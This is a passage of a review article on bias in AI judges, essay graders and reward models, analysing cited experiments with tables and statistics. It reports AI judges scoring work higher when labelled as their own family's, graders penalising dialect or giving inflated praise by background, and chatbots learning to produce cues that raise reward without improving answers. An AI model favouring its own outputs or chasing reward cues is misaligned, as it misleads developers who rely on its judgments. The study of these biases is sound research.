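The label changed the score by 0.43 points, while the true source made almost no difference. Six of the ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own, and lower when it was labelled as another model's, than when it had no label. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised the score of work labelled as its own, by 0.28 points, while GPT-5.5 only lowered the score of work labelled as another model's, by 0.34.

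On research proposals, which are closer to what judges assess in practice, the effect on the overall score was smaller, 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12, so leniency alone does not explain its effect.

The experiment doesn't show whether a group prior causes this. A judge might expect its own work to be better than an unnamed model's, or it might just respond to being told that the work is its own. The ten models are also no longer their developers' latest, although they are much more recent than the judges in the university experiments.

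### Small averages in current models

Popov tested three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, which gave 10,944 marks in total. In the file names, he credited his four texts to Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or nobody. Because he didn't use the names of universities, his results can't show whether current models still favour elite institutions.

The average effects were mostly small. Compared with no label or the name Sergey, an AI label lowered Argon's marks by 0.20 points out of ten and Sol's by 0.09, but raised Sonnet's by 0.12. The largest average effect in Popov's experiment was the 0.28 points Sonnet added when a file name credited a rival AI model instead of nobody. Saraf and colleagues (2025) had earlier found shifts equivalent to about 1.2 points on Popov's scale. On average, no judge marked Chen more than about 0.05 points below Sergey. That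 is much weaker evidence of bias than Germani and Spitale found, but a surname is also a weaker cue than a stated nationality.

The effects on some individual texts are larger than the averages. The table shows how many points each text gained or lost when the name in the file changed from Sergey to Chen.

| Text | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
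| Book extract | −0.08 | +0.07 | −0.35 |
| Chess article | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.01 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.22 | +0.24 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The effect of its own family's name on Sonnet's scores varied even more. Compared with a rival's label, the Claude label lowered the book extract's score by 0.56 points and the chess article's by 0.49, but raised the exam answer's by 0.75. On average, the label lowered scores by only 0.10 points.

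Four texts are too few to show how common such effects are, so Popov ran a second experiment with 90 texts written by AI models and collected 25,920 marks. All three judges gave marks 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI label than under a human name. Popov also split the variation caused by labels into a part that was the same for every text and a part that depended on the text. The text-dependent part was 36% of the total for Sol, 37% for Argon and 82% for Sonnet.

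This experiment also separated a judge's response to its own family's writing from its response to the label. With no label, Argon rated Gemini's texts 0.55 points higher than expected from its general strictness and the quality of Gemini's writing. It rated those same texts only 0.16 points higher with a Gemini label than with a rival's label. Sol also favoured its own family's writing, by 0.34 points, whereas Sonnet marked down Claude's by 0.28. Chae and colleagues found no such preference without labels, perhaps because their selections contained no writing by the models.

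The effect of a label can also depend on how the text reaches the judge, so a developer who tests a judge in one setup can't assume that the result will hold in another. In a small check with one text and one model, Popov compared Claude's marks for the exam answer with and without a Claude label. The label raised the mark by 0.69 points when he used the same online service as in the main experiment and by 0.01 when he supplied the text through Claude's own software, but lowered it by 0.28 when he uploaded the text as a file.

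Sonnet's results, like Argon's marks for Chen, don't fit a fixed expectation about a group. Sonnet may react to any change in the prompt, as DeepSeek's model seemed to do with the conference papers. A label with no information about the author would help to test this. Popov's second experiment included one, "v2", but none of his registered tests compared it with the names.

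## Do automated graders mark students by background?

Automated graders give some groups of students lower marks than human markers do, but a grader with no information about students' backgrounds can produce the same kind of gap. Experiments that change the style of an answer, or tell the grader who wrote it, give more direct evidence about the effect of background. In these experiments, background can lower a mark, raise it, or change the advice that comes with it.

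### Why the strongest group loses most

The best-known gap comes from a study at ETS, an American testing organisation. *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays* (Johnson and Zhang, 2024) tested GPT-4o as a grader without showing it any marked examples. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, published figures from a draft of the study. The model scored 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12 on a scale from 1 to 6. Neither the model nor the human markers were given the students' race.

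Human markers gave an average score of 3.7, and GPT-4o gave 2.8. For Asian American students the averages were 4.3 and 3.2, a gap of 1.1 points, compared with about 0.9 for white, Black and Hispanic students. Johnson and Zhang could not explain the difference and wrote that it "doesn't seem fair".

Asian American students were also the strongest writers in the sample, and GPT-4o rarely gave high marks. It awarded three 6s, while the human markers had awarded 732. A grader that squeezes its marks into a narrower range, which is called score compression, can take the most from whichever group scores highest. Suppose it applied this rule to every essay:

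score = 1/3 + 2/3 × human mark

The rule leaves a 1 unchanged but turns a 4 into a 3 and a 6 into 4.3. It has these effects on groups with different averages:

| Average human mark | Average score under the rule | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 3.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.3 |

The second and third rows match the reported averages for all students and for Asian Americans, even though the rule ignores race. The averages are therefore compatible with a grader that gives equally good essays the same score. The match doesn't show that GPT-4o followed this rule, because any two points lie on some straight line.

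The missing 6s could not have caused the whole difference. The human markers gave a 6 to only 5.6% of the essays. If they gave a 6 to 15% of Asian Americans' essays and 5% of everyone else's, and GPT-4o took one extra point off each of those essays, the shortfalls would differ by 0.10 points, about half the reported difference. The compression must also have affected lower scores, and there is some sign of this, because GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that the human markers had given a 5.

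An uncertain grader can reduce its average error by pulling marks toward the mean, as Kelley's equation does. Many graders are uncertain. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that the models' agreement with human markers mostly fell between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement.

But compression may not explain everything. A reader of The Hechinger Report calculated that GPT-4o's average was 77% of the human average for white students and 73% for Black and Hispanic students. If each group lost about 0.9 points, their human averages were roughly 3.9 and 3.3. Under the rule above, white students should have lost about 1.0 points and Black and Hispanic students about 0.8, so Black and Hispanic students may have lost more than compression explains. The figures are too rounded to support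 a firm conclusion, but Asian Americans may not have been the group marked most unfairly.

A later test of GPT-4o did not reproduce the Asian American gap. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, gave the model a sample essay for each mark and told it how often human markers awarded that mark. On about 5,200 essays, the model's marks for Asian and Pacific Islander students did not differ significantly from the human marks. The differences for most other groups were significant but small.

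The model gave no 6s this time, but human markers had given a 6 to only 0.61% of essays in this collection. Its marks varied less than the human marks within every racial group, as the race-blind explanation requires. The essays and the prompt both differed from those in the ETS study, so it isn't clear which difference removed the gap.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, and the ETS figures are now mainly of historical interest. The arithmetic still applies to any grader that avoids extreme marks.

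### Do writers of some languages get higher marks for similar work?

Comparing students with similar human marks removes some of this difficulty. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) made this comparison using 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of eleven languages. In the public data, every essay is in a low, medium or high band. The grader was a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on 480 marked essays.

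Within each band, the grader gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the European group led by 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium-band essays and 0.30 among high-band essays. The grader moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. It moved 48% of Japanese speakers' high-band essays down to the medium band, compared with 14% of German speakers'.

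The grader favoured Spanish speakers and marked down Korean speakers, although the two groups had written almost equal numbers of the training essays (52 and 56), so an imbalance in those essays does not explain the difference. Gayed leaves two explanations open. Each band covers several marks, and European writers may really be nearer the top of their bands, or the grader may be responding to traces of a first language that the marking guide does not count.

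The division between Europe and East Asia does not describe the pattern very well. The offset in the table is how many standard deviations the grader scored a language's essays above or below the average for their band.

| First language | Essays in the high band | Grader's offset |
|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 |
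| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 |

The grader raises scores for Hindi speakers but not for Italian speakers. Ranking all eleven languages by offset gives nearly the same order as ranking them by share of high-band essays (rank correlation 0.96), so groups that write better on average get more generous scores.

A group prior like the one in Kelley's equation would produce this pattern. England's 2020 exam model openly did something similar, but nobody instructed Gemma to do so.

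Real differences in quality would produce the same order, though. If the marks in each region follow a normal curve that matches the published band shares, a rough calculation suggests that the European essays deserve about 0.15 points more than the East Asian ones in the high band, 0.1 more in the medium band and almost nothing more in the low band.

Errors in the human marks can also contribute to the gap, because a low-band essay from a strong group is more likely than one from a weak group to be a better essay that the markers underrated. If error made up a fifth of the variation in human marks within each region, it would account for about another 0.1 points of the gap in every band. Together, the two effects would explain most of the gap in the high band and about half of it in the other two. The rest might be bias, or the assumptions might be wrong. The exact human marks would help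 settle the question, but the public data do not include them.

### Can a grader tell who is writing?

*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an unlabelled essay reveals about its writer. GPT-4o read 5,592 essays from the same collection as the ETS study and guessed each student's gender and whether they were a native English speaker. In separate sessions, it scored the essays without any information about the students.

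GPT-4o guessed gender for only 8% of the essays and answered "uncertain" for the rest. Its gender guesses were right 92% of the time. It guessed language background for almost every essay and was right 82% of the time on average across the six essay topics.

Always answering "native" would have beaten that second figure, because about 90% of the students were native speakers. GPT-4o did better than this baseline on only one topic, distance learning, where a quarter of the students were non-native speakers. It classified 86% of the students on that topic correctly, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

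On another topic, only 26 of 875 students were non-native speakers. GPT-4o mislabelled so many students that at least four in five of those it labelled non-native must have been native speakers. A grader that adjusted marks based on these guesses would mostly adjust native speakers' marks.

Yang and colleagues then compared scoring errors. When GPT-4o had correctly predicted the student's language background, its scores for non-native speakers were on average 0.21 points further from the human marks than its scores for native speakers. When its prediction was wrong or "uncertain", the errors were slightly smaller for non-native speakers than for native speakers. They conclude that bias is more pronounced when the model correctly identifies a student's background. They found no comparable pattern for gender across the whole set of essays.

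But sorting essays by whether the model guessed correctly also sorts them by how they are written. Among the correct guesses, the non-native speakers' English is probably more recognisably non-native than the native speakers', and among the wrong guesses this difference shrinks or reverses. A grader whose scores depended on unusual phrasing, and not on the writer's group, would therefore show the same pattern.

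The direction of the errors is also unclear. In a regression, GPT-4o's correct recognition of non-native speakers was associated with a positive change in scoring error overall, although the effect was significant in the opposite direction for one of the six topics. Yang and colleagues do not say whether a positive error means a score that was too high or too low, so the result does not show whether the students GPT-4o recognised gained or lost marks.

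### The same answer in a different style

Researchers can hold the content constant by rewriting one answer in several styles. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* created correct answers to 60 questions, divided equally among mathematics, programming and essays. It then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with non-native phrasing. An informal mathematics answer began "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides".

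Two models graded everything from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, writing style, informal language or non-standard English. They still took points off the essays:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | −1.90 | −1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | −1.35 | −0.90 |
| Grammar errors | −0.60 | −0.30 |

The instruction did not remove the penalty. It may have reduced it, but the researchers did not run the same test without the instruction, so there is no way to tell from their results. This evidence is not enough to support their conclusion that the bias lies too deep for prompting to override.

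Style had little effect on grades in mathematics and programming, except that Qwen scored mathematics answers 0.40 points lower when they had non-native phrasing. This is only weak evidence that the models grade mathematics fairly, because they gave nearly all the answers close to full marks, leaving few deductions in which bias could appear.

The essay result has its own weakness, because casual wording can make an argument vaguer even though it doesn't change the solution to an equation. The researchers set one reference mark for each question themselves, and no outside marker checked that the rewritten essays were as good as the originals.

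Even if they were, the penalty doesn't have to come from a belief about a group, because a grader may mark down slang no matter who uses it. Students whose background shapes how they write still lose marks for something the teacher told the grader to ignore.

*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) changed the details in a mathematics worksheet instead of its style. One version mentioned an expensive grocery shop, a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned a discount shop, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Four of the six answers were right in both versions. Eight models graded each version 30 times.

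Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the richer student about 10 percentage points higher, and GPT-4 Turbo scored that student 2 points higher. The other six models showed no significant difference, but several models gave full marks despite the two wrong answers. The experiment used one pair of worksheets, so any difference might depend on a particular detail. A quinceañera also suggests ethnicity as well as income.

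### When the grader knows the student's background

A grader that is told about the student doesn't have to guess their background. In *Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored 652 short personal texts by adolescents on a 100-point scale. Adding a demographic profile raised scores by 2.2 points on average. Adding a marking guide lowered them by 3.0, and adding both left them about the same.

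The researchers suspect that newer models inflate marginalised students' scores to seem fair. Their figures fit at least as well with the simpler explanation that a profile of any kind makes these models give higher scores, since White students gained 1.7 points and Hispanic students gained 1.8. Scores for Asian and Black students did not change significantly, although that alone doesn't show that they gained less than the others. The profiles also combined race, gender identity and sexuality with an invented income and religion, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one of these.

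A profile can also change which qualities a grader emphasises. *Feedback or Filtering?* (2026) used the same 652 texts, added Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the reasons the models gave. With a profile, the emphasis shifted from emotional insight towards grammar and structure, and scores rose overall. One student's reference to fan fiction seemed playful when the text was anonymous, but a model called it off-topic when the profile included the student's race and religion.

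People can also reveal their background to a chatbot gradually, through hints in conversation. *EDUBIAS* (Rooein, Benedetto and Hovy, 2026) introduces a data set designed to separate the effect of such hints from that of a stated profile. Six models assess 40 essays under three conditions: with no information about the person, after a conversation history that hints at their background, and with that background stated outright. The histories and profiles belong to 200 simulated people based on real survey respondents. If the hints alone changed the assessments, deleting the profile from a prompt would not make a grader blind to background.

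### Why extra praise can be an error

An automated grader may give a student the right mark but the wrong advice. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth-grade students. They then repeated the request with one added sentence, such as "The student is Black / African American" or "The student has a learning disability designation", and identified which words became more or less common in the comments.

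When the prompt described the student as Black, the models used words such as "great", "powerful" and "excellent" more often than for a white student, and "evidence", "unclear" and "correct" less often. Students described as Hispanic got more comments about English and family. Those labeled English language learners got more comments about spelling and verbs, and fewer about arguments and counterarguments. When the prompt said the student had a learning disability, the models recommended shorter and simpler sentences.

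Tan and colleagues measured the shift by taking the 20 most distinctive words for each label and calculating their share of the feedback, leaving out common words and words from the essay topics. The words for Black students made up 1.0% of the feedback when the prompt included no background and 2.9% when it identified the student as Black. For English language learners, the share rose from 4.9% to 8.7%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had chosen words that were more common under each label, so the size of the increase is more informative than its statistical significance. Names alone had smaller and less consistent effects.

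Extra praise can be just as wrong about an individual as a low mark. Suppose an essay tells a moving personal story but offers no evidence for its main claim. Useful feedback would mention both. If a model praises the story but ignores the missing evidence because the student is Black, its feedback is less accurate and the student doesn't learn what to fix. An examiner who later reads a similar essay without knowing the student's race will still notice the problem.

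Praise can come from a low expectation. Suppose a grader expects an essay worth 3 from one student and 5 from another, and both hand in essays worth 4. The first student has done better than expected and the second worse, so the grader praises one and criticizes the other for work of the same quality. With the same expectations, Kelley's equation would give the first student the *lower* mark. A low expectation for a group can therefore lead to both lower scores and kinder comments for its members.

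Human teachers do something similar. Tan and colleagues cite research showing that teachers, especially white teachers, tend to praise minority students too much and avoid criticising them, partly for fear of seeming racist.

There is a case for using some of these labels, because they can help a teacher choose how to explain a fault. The prompt asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, and a teacher might reasonably explain things more simply to a student with a learning disability. But the essay itself shows whether a sentence is too long or a claim lacks evidence, so a label is no reason to stop looking for these faults.

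### Where the results conflict

Whether automated graders give Asian students higher or lower marks than human markers do depends on the grader. The Hechinger Report also describes two older systems, ETS's e-rater and a grader from a 2021 competition that used the language model BERT. Both gave some Asian students higher marks than human markers did.

| Grader | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|
| e-rater (2012 study) | TOEFL writers from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong | Higher than human marks |
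| BERT grader (2021 competition) | Asian Americans on a reading test | Higher than human marks |
| GPT-4o, Johnson and Zhang | Asian Americans | Larger shortfall than other groups |
| GPT-4o, Burleigh and colleagues | Asian and Pacific Islander students | No significant difference from human marks |
| Gemma 3, Gayed | Speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean | Lower than other writers in the same band |

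Some of these results are compatible, because Asian American teenagers may be native English speakers, unlike TOEFL candidates. But e-rater and Gemma graded the same kind of test and erred in opposite directions for similar groups of writers. E-rater may have rewarded well-structured paragraphs that students had memorised, even when the essay was off-topic. If so, its error came from the limits of what it could detect in an essay, rather than from a fixed bias about Asian writers that later graders might share.

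Experiments with stated backgrounds also give conflicting results. In Warr's early test, ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores when a profile mentioned a low income, whereas the 2026 study of adolescents' texts found higher scores across income groups when the prompt included a profile. Burleigh and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT gave higher scores to students described as Black or white than to those described as Hispanic or whose race was not stated. In the 2026 study, a profile raised Hispanic students' scores but had no significant effect on Black students' scores. The models, tasks and profiles all differed, so these studies cannot show which groups graders generally favour.

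Findings of no difference are hard to interpret because the studies are often small. *Fairness-aware artificial intelligence tutoring for multilingual learners* (2026) found no significant differences between five language groups in the length or readability of GPT's feedback. *Conditional validity in LLM-mediated L2 assessment* (2026), a review of AI in second-language testing, found only nine studies that compared groups of learners, and none that compared dialects. The median group had 34 people. A study comparing two groups of that size would miss a difference as large as Gayed's offset for French speakers about three times in four.

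## What group assumptions do reward models make?

Reward models often give text written in a dialect a lower score than the same text in mainstream English, though the result can reverse with a different set of texts. When reward models and LLM judges stand in for people's opinions, they can also misjudge those people by inferring one person's taste from a demographic profile. Either error can spread further than a grader's error because developers use rewards to train other models.

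### Do reward models mark down dialect?

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They started from RewardBench, a standard test that pairs each prompt with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, which left 1,843 prompts. They then used software to rewrite every prompt and answer in the dialect, with ten rules for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. For example, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

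A reward model is right when it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 were right less often on the dialect versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. On the PIN question, one model scored a refusal higher in the mainstream English version but scored an answer that supplied the PIN higher in the dialect version.

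The models seem to lose accuracy because they read the dialect less well, like the employer in Phelps's model whose test is less informative about one group. A fixed penalty for dialect would not explain the loss, since both answers in a pair were in the same dialect and the penalty would cancel out. Mire and colleagues suggest that the cause is the preference data used to train the models, which contain little African American Language. Training can also widen such a gap while improving accuracy for every group. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024), one round of further training raised a model's accuracy at working out what speakers wanted by 29% for American English, 20% for Nigerian English and 15% for Indian English.

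Mire and colleagues tested for a direct penalty by comparing the scores of the same text in both varieties. On the rewritten RewardBench texts, all 17 models scored mainstream English higher. On 2,365 human-written pairs, only six did, while nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference.

The two sets differ in which version is the translation. In RewardBench, the original text is in mainstream English and software translated it into the dialect. In the human-written pairs, the originals are tweets, other online posts and speech in African American Language, which people translated into mainstream English. A model that preferred originals to translations would produce some of this reversal. The software's output can read oddly. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, speakers of the dialect rated the results 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01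 for naturalness. The human-written texts also have a weakness, because they came without prompts and look little like a chatbot's answers.

*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) also found that reward models' preferences between dialects varied. The models scored isolated words found only in African American English higher than words found only in the standard variety, but they penalised dialect in longer passages of reasoning. The size of the penalty depended on the task and the model.

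Mire and colleagues then tested whether reward models score an answer higher when it matches the user's variety of English. The models preferred mainstream answers almost as strongly when the prompt was in African American Language (an average of 0.57 on a standardised scale) as when it was in mainstream English (0.62). A chatbot trained on these scores would be rewarded for steering every conversation towards mainstream English. This test used the software's translations, so the preference may partly be a response to awkward text. It is also unclear whether users want a chatbot to copy their dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it used standard English.

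Stated identities can also shift rewards. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that adding a few words about race or gender before a text changed which answer reward models preferred. Reward models built on different language models developed similar biases, so the study attributes the bias mainly to the preference data.

### Do unequal average rewards prove unequal treatment?

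Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared different texts by different groups, whereas Mire and colleagues compared two versions of one text. The groups were researchers in eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. For each field, Song and Yao's team collected 2,000 papers, turned each title into a request for an abstract, and had eight reward models score the real abstract as the answer.

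Average rewards differed significantly between fields for every model, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. Song and colleagues conclude that all eight reward models are unfair to some groups. They reason that experts wrote all the abstracts, so a fair model should give every field the same average.

That conclusion holds only if the abstracts are equally good answers, which Song and colleagues assume but do not test. Abstracts written by experts can differ in length, technical language and how closely they follow the title. A mathematician may need only two sentences, while a biologist describes methods and results. A reward model that scores longer answers higher would then favour biology even if it associated nothing with biologists. If a developer forced the average scores to be equal across fields, perhaps through a fairness constraint in training, the model could end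 up rewarding worse answers in some fields.

The usual Bradley–Terry training gives no direct basis for comparing rewards for different prompts, because the model only compares two answers to the same prompt. If it gave every answer to a physics prompt three extra points, it would fit the training data equally well, and the extra points wouldn't push a chatbot trained on it to answer physics prompts differently. They would matter only if someone used the rewards to rank physics papers against economics papers.

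Song and colleagues also report that the best reward models are the fairest, but their measure depends on the zero point of each model's reward scale, which is arbitrary. They divide the largest gap between fields by the model's average reward. The result is about 10% for ArmoRM and 12% for Nemotron, the two models that ranked highest on RewardBench, and between 40% and 263% in absolute value for the others. If two fields average 1 and 2, the gap is 67% of the mean. Adding 10 to every reward cuts it to 9% without changing which responses the model prefers.

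The share of variation that lies between fields doesn't have this fault. Song and colleagues' test statistics imply that this share is about 3% for ArmoRM, 16% for Nemotron and 18% for the worst model, so Nemotron has the second-largest differences between fields of the eight models. Even for the worst model, more than four-fifths of the variation is within fields.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested the claim about better models more broadly by giving reward models pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. Among 24 models with RewardBench results, those with higher scores more often avoided stereotypes about race (correlation 0.56) and religion (0.52). For gender, the correlation was −0.37 and not quite significant. These tests concern the people a text describes rather than its author, but they show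 that a good benchmark score doesn't guarantee low bias.

They also show how an average can hide bias. One popular reward model, Skywork-8B, looks almost neutral overall:

| Subject of the stereotype | How often the sentence against the stereotype won |
|---|---|
| Gender | 36% |
| Profession | 42% |
| Race | 57% |
| Religion | 60% |
| All pairs | 49% |

A second test changed only the pronouns in a sentence. Skywork-8B scored male versions higher and two other leading models scored female ones higher, although the models' preference data partly overlapped. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore suspect that the direction of gender bias depends largely on the individual training run. That is hard to reconcile with the similar biases in the prefix study, unless stated identities and pronouns affect reward models differently.

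### Can a profile predict what one person prefers?

Reward models learn from people who often disagree, so a developer may want to know how women, or older people, would rate an answer. But it is a mistake to predict one person's rating from their demographic profile. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) connected this mistake with Robinson's work in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. They point out that white raters may label African American English as toxic more often on average, but that this isn't necessarily true of every white rater.

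One study tested whether group information helps a model predict how individuals judge the toxicity of online comments, using 111,780 judgments from 5,002 people. The basic model learned each person's rating habits from that person's own ratings. A second version added a component shared by everyone of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept those components but shuffled people between groups at random, to check whether any improvement came only from the model being larger.

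Using real groups did not clearly improve the predictions. On a 100-point accuracy measure, predictions for women scored 62.2 with no groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random ones. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences was significant for any group.

Kelley's equation suggests that the group added little partly because the model had already learned from many of each person's ratings. The data included about 22 ratings per person on average. Orlikowski and colleagues accept that a group average can still be a useful starting point. Predicting the ratings of someone new is a harder test.

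Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Beyond Demographics* on five tasks, including judging politeness and offensiveness. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict each person's ratings from the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, this profile improved predictions, but an arbitrary ID number for each person improved them much more. For new people, predictions with the profile were barely better than those from the text alone.

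The gains for familiar raters came mostly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. Profiles shared by many people brought no consistent gain. The model had used the profiles to identify individual raters and had learned little about how age or race relates to ratings.

#### Group averages are easier

Predicting a group's average is a different task, and models can do it fairly well. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked language models what percentage of men, women or non-binary people would find a comment toxic. They compared each estimate with the share of that group's members who had called the comment toxic. For women, one estimate from a good model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's answers.

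If 60% of women would call a comment toxic, the average of four women's answers typically misses that figure by about 24 percentage points. Even if a developer knew the exact figure and predicted that every woman would call the comment toxic, the prediction would be wrong for 40% of them.

The models did worse on narrower groups, such as people of a particular race, gender and education, and generally on less common ones. Asking a model to reason first sometimes made its estimate worse, because it applied its own definition of toxicity instead of predicting what people would say. A model can also get a group's average right just from how toxic a comment seems to people in general. When Amin and colleagues tested whether models could predict the *difference* between men's and non-binary people's ratings, human guessers did better than most of the models.

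Models appear to have the same weakness when predicting answers to opinion surveys. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models' predictions for demographic groups with a baseline that gave every group the survey's average answer. The models beat this baseline in only 157 of 4,440 comparisons. The baseline had an advantage because it used the real survey results, but it contained no information about how groups differ.

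#### Whom does a demographic profile help?

When given no demographic profile, the 23 judges in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* best matched the ratings of White and college-educated people. Telling a judge to answer as a member of another group did not reliably correct this. Among the 12 judges with the further training that chatbots receive, it brought ratings closer to the named group's for five, made no difference for two and made the match worse for five.

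Adding a profile mostly helped groups that the judges already matched well. On average, it moved these judges closer to White people and men but further from Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss was on Black women's judgments of offensiveness. The table compares each group's real difference from the overall human average with the change its profile caused. Ratings run from 0 to 1, so one step on the original five-point scale is 0.25.

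| Judgment | Profile | Real difference | Change in the judges' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The judges overestimated one difference between groups, reported another that doesn't exist, nearly missed a third and got the direction of the fourth wrong. The real differences are also small. Black raters scored comments only a fifth of a step more offensive than average, which helps explain why race is such a weak predictor of one person's rating.

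Reward models may have a different default from the judges. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven older reward models with opinion surveys and found that the opinions they favored were closest to those of people from the American South who had less formal education. Adding a demographic profile changed these opinions only slightly, and most of the models matched the target group better without it.

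### What happens when a chatbot trains on a biased reward?

When developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, they usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the starting model. If training finds the best trade-off, two answers to the same prompt end up with these odds:

new odds = old odds × e^(reward gap / β)

Suppose two answers have the same content, but one is in mainstream English and the other in dialect, and the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either. Raters chose the mainstream version 55% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.2 under the Bradley–Terry model.

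| β | Chance of the mainstream answer | Chance of the dialect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% |

When the penalty is weak, the chatbot almost always gives the answer that raters only slightly prefer. If better content earns the dialect answer an extra 0.1, the mainstream answer still leads by 0.1, and at a β of 0.05 the chatbot gives the worse answer 88% of the time. The chatbot likewise learns to produce any other group cue that raises the reward, such as the phrasing of a well-educated writer, whether or not the answer improves.

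This derivation assumes that training reaches the ideal trade-off. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same steps to a different rating bias and notes that nobody has yet measured the size of the effect in real systems.

*DiaLLM* (2026), however, rewarded dialect on purpose, training models to write in particular varieties of English. Both people and LLM judges recognised the results as distinct. The training method that earned the highest dialect reward was not the one evaluators found most convincing, so a model can get better at earning the reward without sounding more authentic.

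In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) added pairs to a small model's preference data in which the preferred reply was a dialect version of the rejected one. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, 14% of the data, did not make the model match users' dialect on features missing from those pairs. With 60,000 added pairs, a third of the data, matching increased in all four training runs. The model also began to use dialect with people who wrote in standard English, at 0.1 to 1.1 features per 100 words.

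Ordinary training data contain no such deliberate reward, and Kou and colleagues' other results show why the effect is hard to see there. They followed ten families of open models through each stage of training. Before any chatbot training, OLMo-2-7B, a typical model, picked up only 2% of the difference between requests in African American English and in standard English. That share fell to almost nothing when the model learned from example answers, before it saw any preference data. The equal starting odds in the table are unrealistic for this dialect because the preference stage had almost no dialect left to remove.

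Kou and colleagues measured how the preference stage changed the probability of two versions of the same reply, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English. After they adjusted for how likely each reply had been beforehand, the stage favoured replies that matched British or Australian spelling more than replies that matched African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in all ten families. Without the adjustment, one family showed the opposite.

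This is the closest measurement of the effect in ordinary training, but it is not conclusive. Kou and colleagues chose the test after registering their plans, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. Learning from example answers produced the same contrast, so preferences are not its only source. The models also learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so the result does not show how the biases Mire and colleagues found would affect a chatbot.

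Preference training may also leave a model's assumptions about speakers largely unchanged. *Aligning to What?* (2025) measured which traits models associate with African American English and found that most of these associations barely changed after this training, even when the preference data were in the dialect.

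## Why can a judge agree with people overall and fail on single outputs?

A judge's overall correlation with trusted scores combines agreement about which prompts get higher scores with agreement about which answers to the same prompt are better. Only the second helps a developer choose between answers. How much each contributes depends on whether scores vary more between prompts or between answers to the same prompt.

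### Two sources of agreement

Let S be the judge's score for an answer and O the trusted score, or reference. An answer can score above the overall average because its prompt draws good answers, or because it is better than the other answers to that prompt:

S − S̄ = (S_p − S̄) + (S − S_p)

Here S̄ is the average of all the judge's scores and S_p is the average for the prompt. The reference score splits in the same way. The covariance of S and O is the average of (S − S̄) × (O − Ō), and multiplying this out gives four products. Two of them combine a difference between prompts with a difference between answers. They average to zero, because the answers' differences from their own prompt's average always sum to zero. That leaves

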